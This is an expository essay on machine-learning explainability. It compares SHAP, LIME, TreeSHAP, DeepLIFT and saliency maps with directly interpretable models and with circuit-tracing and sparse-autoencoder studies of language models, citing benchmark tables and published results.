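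| Method | Income | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, income asked first | 0.475 | 0.075 |
| Path-dependent, home asked first | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Conditional or interventional average | 0.275 | 0.275 |

When only home ownership is known, the first tree gives each income branch half the weight and returns 0.5. But 45 of the 50 home-owners have a high income, so the conditional average is 0.9.

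*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) constructs a similar reversal with two trees that score almost the same on the measures training algorithms use to choose questions. Chance differences in training could therefore decide which feature ranks highest. Access to the internals makes the explanation worse here, because the scores depend on the order of the questions as well as on what the model does. The interventional option doesn't have this problem. Kumar and colleagues also point out that Kernel SHAP and path-dependent TreeSHAP use different definitions, so a disagreement between them isn't necessarily sampling error.

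### Stability in a neural network

DeepLIFT compares a neural network's activity on an input with its activity on a baseline, then passes the difference in output back through the layers. For example, a single unit might compute income plus savings minus 1 and return 0 if the result is negative. For an applicant with an income of 1 and savings of 2, and a baseline of zero for both, the output rises from 0 to 2. DeepLIFT's basic rule divides the 2 in proportion to the inputs, so income gets 2/3 and savings get 4/3, whereas the Shapley values are 1/2 and 3/2.

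DeepSHAP uses DeepLIFT's rules to approximate Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey say the approximation is exact for networks built from linear layers and units of this type if the baseline is fixed, but the calculation above is a counterexample. DeepLIFT does give an answer without random sampling.

In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) measured the stability of explanations from LIME, SHAP and DeepLIFT, which uses the model's internals. They trained a neural network on each of five tabular data sets. For each record, they made slightly altered copies that looked like real data and kept the same predicted class. The stability score is the average rank correlation between the record's explanation and those of its copies.

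| Data set | LIME | SHAP | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Bank marketing | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Home-equity credit | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| Breast cancer | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| White wine | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.93 |

DeepLIFT did better by a wide margin in every comparison, but its lead is more certain than the size of that lead. Vascotto and colleagues had already chosen DeepLIFT because it behaved more consistently in preliminary tests. They report no sample sizes for LIME or SHAP in their appendix, so some of the gap may be noise that more samples would remove, as the near-perfect agreement between Patel's SHAP runs suggests. Rank correlation also falls when features with scores close to zero swap ranks.

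An explanation can also be stable because it doesn't depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroyed what the network had learned. Maps from two popular gradient-based methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, barely changed when the researchers randomized the higher layers. Such maps can't explain how the trained network distinguished between classes. Some resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. Maps from plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM did change.

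In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) examined a family of methods that modify how signals pass backwards through a network, and found that all except DeepLIFT ignored the parameters of later layers. So DeepLIFT's stability probably doesn't come from ignoring the network. Vascotto and colleagues didn't test faithfulness, though. Stronger evidence that using internals improves faithfulness comes from Bilodeau and colleagues, who found that plain gradients sometimes beat SHAP on questions about small changes.

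### Models that people can read directly

Another way to give up generality is to use a model that needs no separate explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this should be the normal choice for high-stakes decisions. She reasons that a simple post-hoc explanation that matched a black box completely could replace it, so post-hoc explanations must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation is wrong for one case in ten, a user can't tell whether it is wrong for the current one.

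The argument works well against a surrogate model that is claimed to reproduce the black box, but it is weaker against an answer to a narrow question. For example, the statement "This loan would still be approved without the guarantor" can be exactly true even if nobody understands the model.

Rudin also argues that explanations leave out too much, using a white-box method as her example. A map of the parts of a picture that an image classifier relied on looked nearly the same for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". The map didn't show how the network used those parts.

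Rudin's best-known example in favour of readable models is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information, but a model with three rules was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. A defendant can check its prediction by hand. But Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether simple models can match complicated machine-learned ones.

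Broader comparisons of accuracy disagree. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common alternatives on 20 tabular data sets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) used 51 data sets, selected by hand from 1,053, and tuned every model heavily. It rated the models by how often each beat the others, with an untuned random forest fixed at 1,000 points. Its additive model was the Explainable Boosting Machine, which adds up a curve for each feature and can include terms for pairs of features.

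| Model | Rating | How much lower the best model's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,532 | 8.3% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 1,292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest, tuned | 1,201 | 14.9% |
| Linear model | 919 | 30.6% |

By the rating formula, the neural network should beat the additive model on about 83% of data sets. Choosing the additive model therefore means a real loss of accuracy, and that loss has grown since. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that the strongest version of its model, a neural network trained in advance on many tables, is rated more than 200 points above every competitor from outside its family. But the additive model did better than the random forest, so someone who uses SHAP to explain a random forest may be giving up readability without gaining accuracy.

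Benchmarks with fixed data also can't measure one advantage Rudin sees in interpretable models, that they help people correct the data. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The team could understand the results and so correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly. A post-hoc explanation can also help in this way, but only if it reveals the error.

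Finding a good readable model takes work. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 methods for building such models on 216 data sets. For classification, they found no stable ranking of the methods, and the properties of a data set didn't reliably predict which method would do best. Methods that search for very compact models also took much longer to train.

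A readable model can also mislead people about the world. Lundberg and colleagues simulated deaths that depended only on age and body mass index, with the highest risk at both extremes of the index. A linear model couldn't represent that curve, so it gave weight to irrelevant features that happened to vary with it. Boosted trees used only the two real causes, and TreeSHAP reported this correctly. The result is evidence against linear models more than against readable models in general, since an additive model with a curve for each feature could also have fitted the pattern.

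The most serious limit on Rudin's advice is its narrow range, since most of her evidence comes from tables with meaningful columns. She argues that designers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but nobody has built a directly readable model that matches the leading systems in language or vision. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the data depends on interactions among many features, as it does in language. For a frontier language model, the realistic alternative to a model-agnostic explanation is to study the network's own computation.

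### A step between the question and the answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" when asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They trained a substitute for parts of the network, made of components that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then mapped how the active components influenced one another.

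The word "Dallas" activated components for Texas, although the prompt didn't mention Texas. Together with components that responded to the request for a capital, these promoted the answer "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas components in the original model and activated ones for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". They also found a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to have both reasoned through the state and used a simple association.

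SHAP could score only words in the input, such as "Dallas", "state" and "capital", so it couldn't give a score to Texas. Taking more samples or scoring combinations of words wouldn't help. If a second model had memorised a list of cities and capitals, and gave the same outputs on every shortened version of the prompt, LIME and SHAP would explain both models identically, even though only the first works out the state. Someone could look for the difference by asking about other cities, but they would first have to suspect it.

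The method often fails to produce such a clear account. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even these examples capture only a small part of what the model was doing. The substitute model doesn't reproduce the original model perfectly, and the method doesn't explain why the original model's attention moved information from one word to another.

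Sparse autoencoders, a related tool that also divides a network's activity into components people can try to name, have had setbacks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025) that sparse autoencoders detected harmful intent in prompts less well than a simple linear classifier trained on the network's raw activity. The team then made this line of research a lower priority. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the idea of the 2018 randomization test and found that components from networks with random weights got interpretability scores similar to those from trained networks. A plausible name for a component is therefore weak evidence about what a network has learned. The California experiment is stronger evidence, because the researchers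 changed the component and correctly predicted the new answer.

Few studies grade internal and model-agnostic methods on the same scale. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) does so with five levels of evidence, from basic accuracy to predictions that new experiments confirm. SPEX, which finds interactions using only a model's inputs and outputs, partly met three levels. CD-T, which traces groups of attention heads inside a network, partly met four, but neither method had led to a confirmed prediction.

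One example of CD-T explained a model that graded prostate cancers from pathology reports. The attention heads it traced mean nothing to a urologist, so the final explanation was a list of the words those heads focused on, much like the output of LIME.

The highest grade went to iterative random forests, which look for features that repeatedly appear together on the paths of a forest's trees. In a study of heart disease, laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene interactions that the method suggested. That is impressive, but five is a small number, and the experiments confirmed facts about biology, not about the model. The grading system was also modelled on this method, and Yu helped to develop all three of the methods graded.

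### When the architecture changes

The comparison also depends on how long a white-box tool remains useful. CD-T adapts contextual decomposition, which researchers developed for an older type of language network and had to rework for transformers. The substitute network that revealed the Texas step works for only one model, so each new model needs its own. LIME needed no such changes to run on language models, although turning their answers into numbers took some effort.

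TreeSHAP works best on tabular data, where boosted trees were the usual choice when Lundberg and colleagues developed it. Neural networks, which TreeSHAP can't explain, now hold the top places in the rankings for such data. Analysts can train trees to imitate a network and run TreeSHAP on those trees. This makes the method usable on any model, but its exact scores then describe the trees rather than the network.
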